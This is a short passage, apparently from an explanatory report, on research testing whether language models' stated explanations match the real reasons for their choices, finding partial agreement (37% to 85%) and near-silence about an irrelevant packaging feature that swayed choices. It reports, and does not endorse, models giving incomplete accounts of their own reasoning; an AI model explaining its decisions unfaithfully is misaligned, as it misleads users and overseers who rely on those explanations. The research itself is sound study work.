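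The match ranged from 37% to 85%, depending on the model and the subject. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models' explanations mentioned that feature less than 1% of the time. The explanations therefore contain information about the reasons for the models' choices, but a learner that took every explanation at face value would often be wrong about the reason, even if it could predict the next choice.
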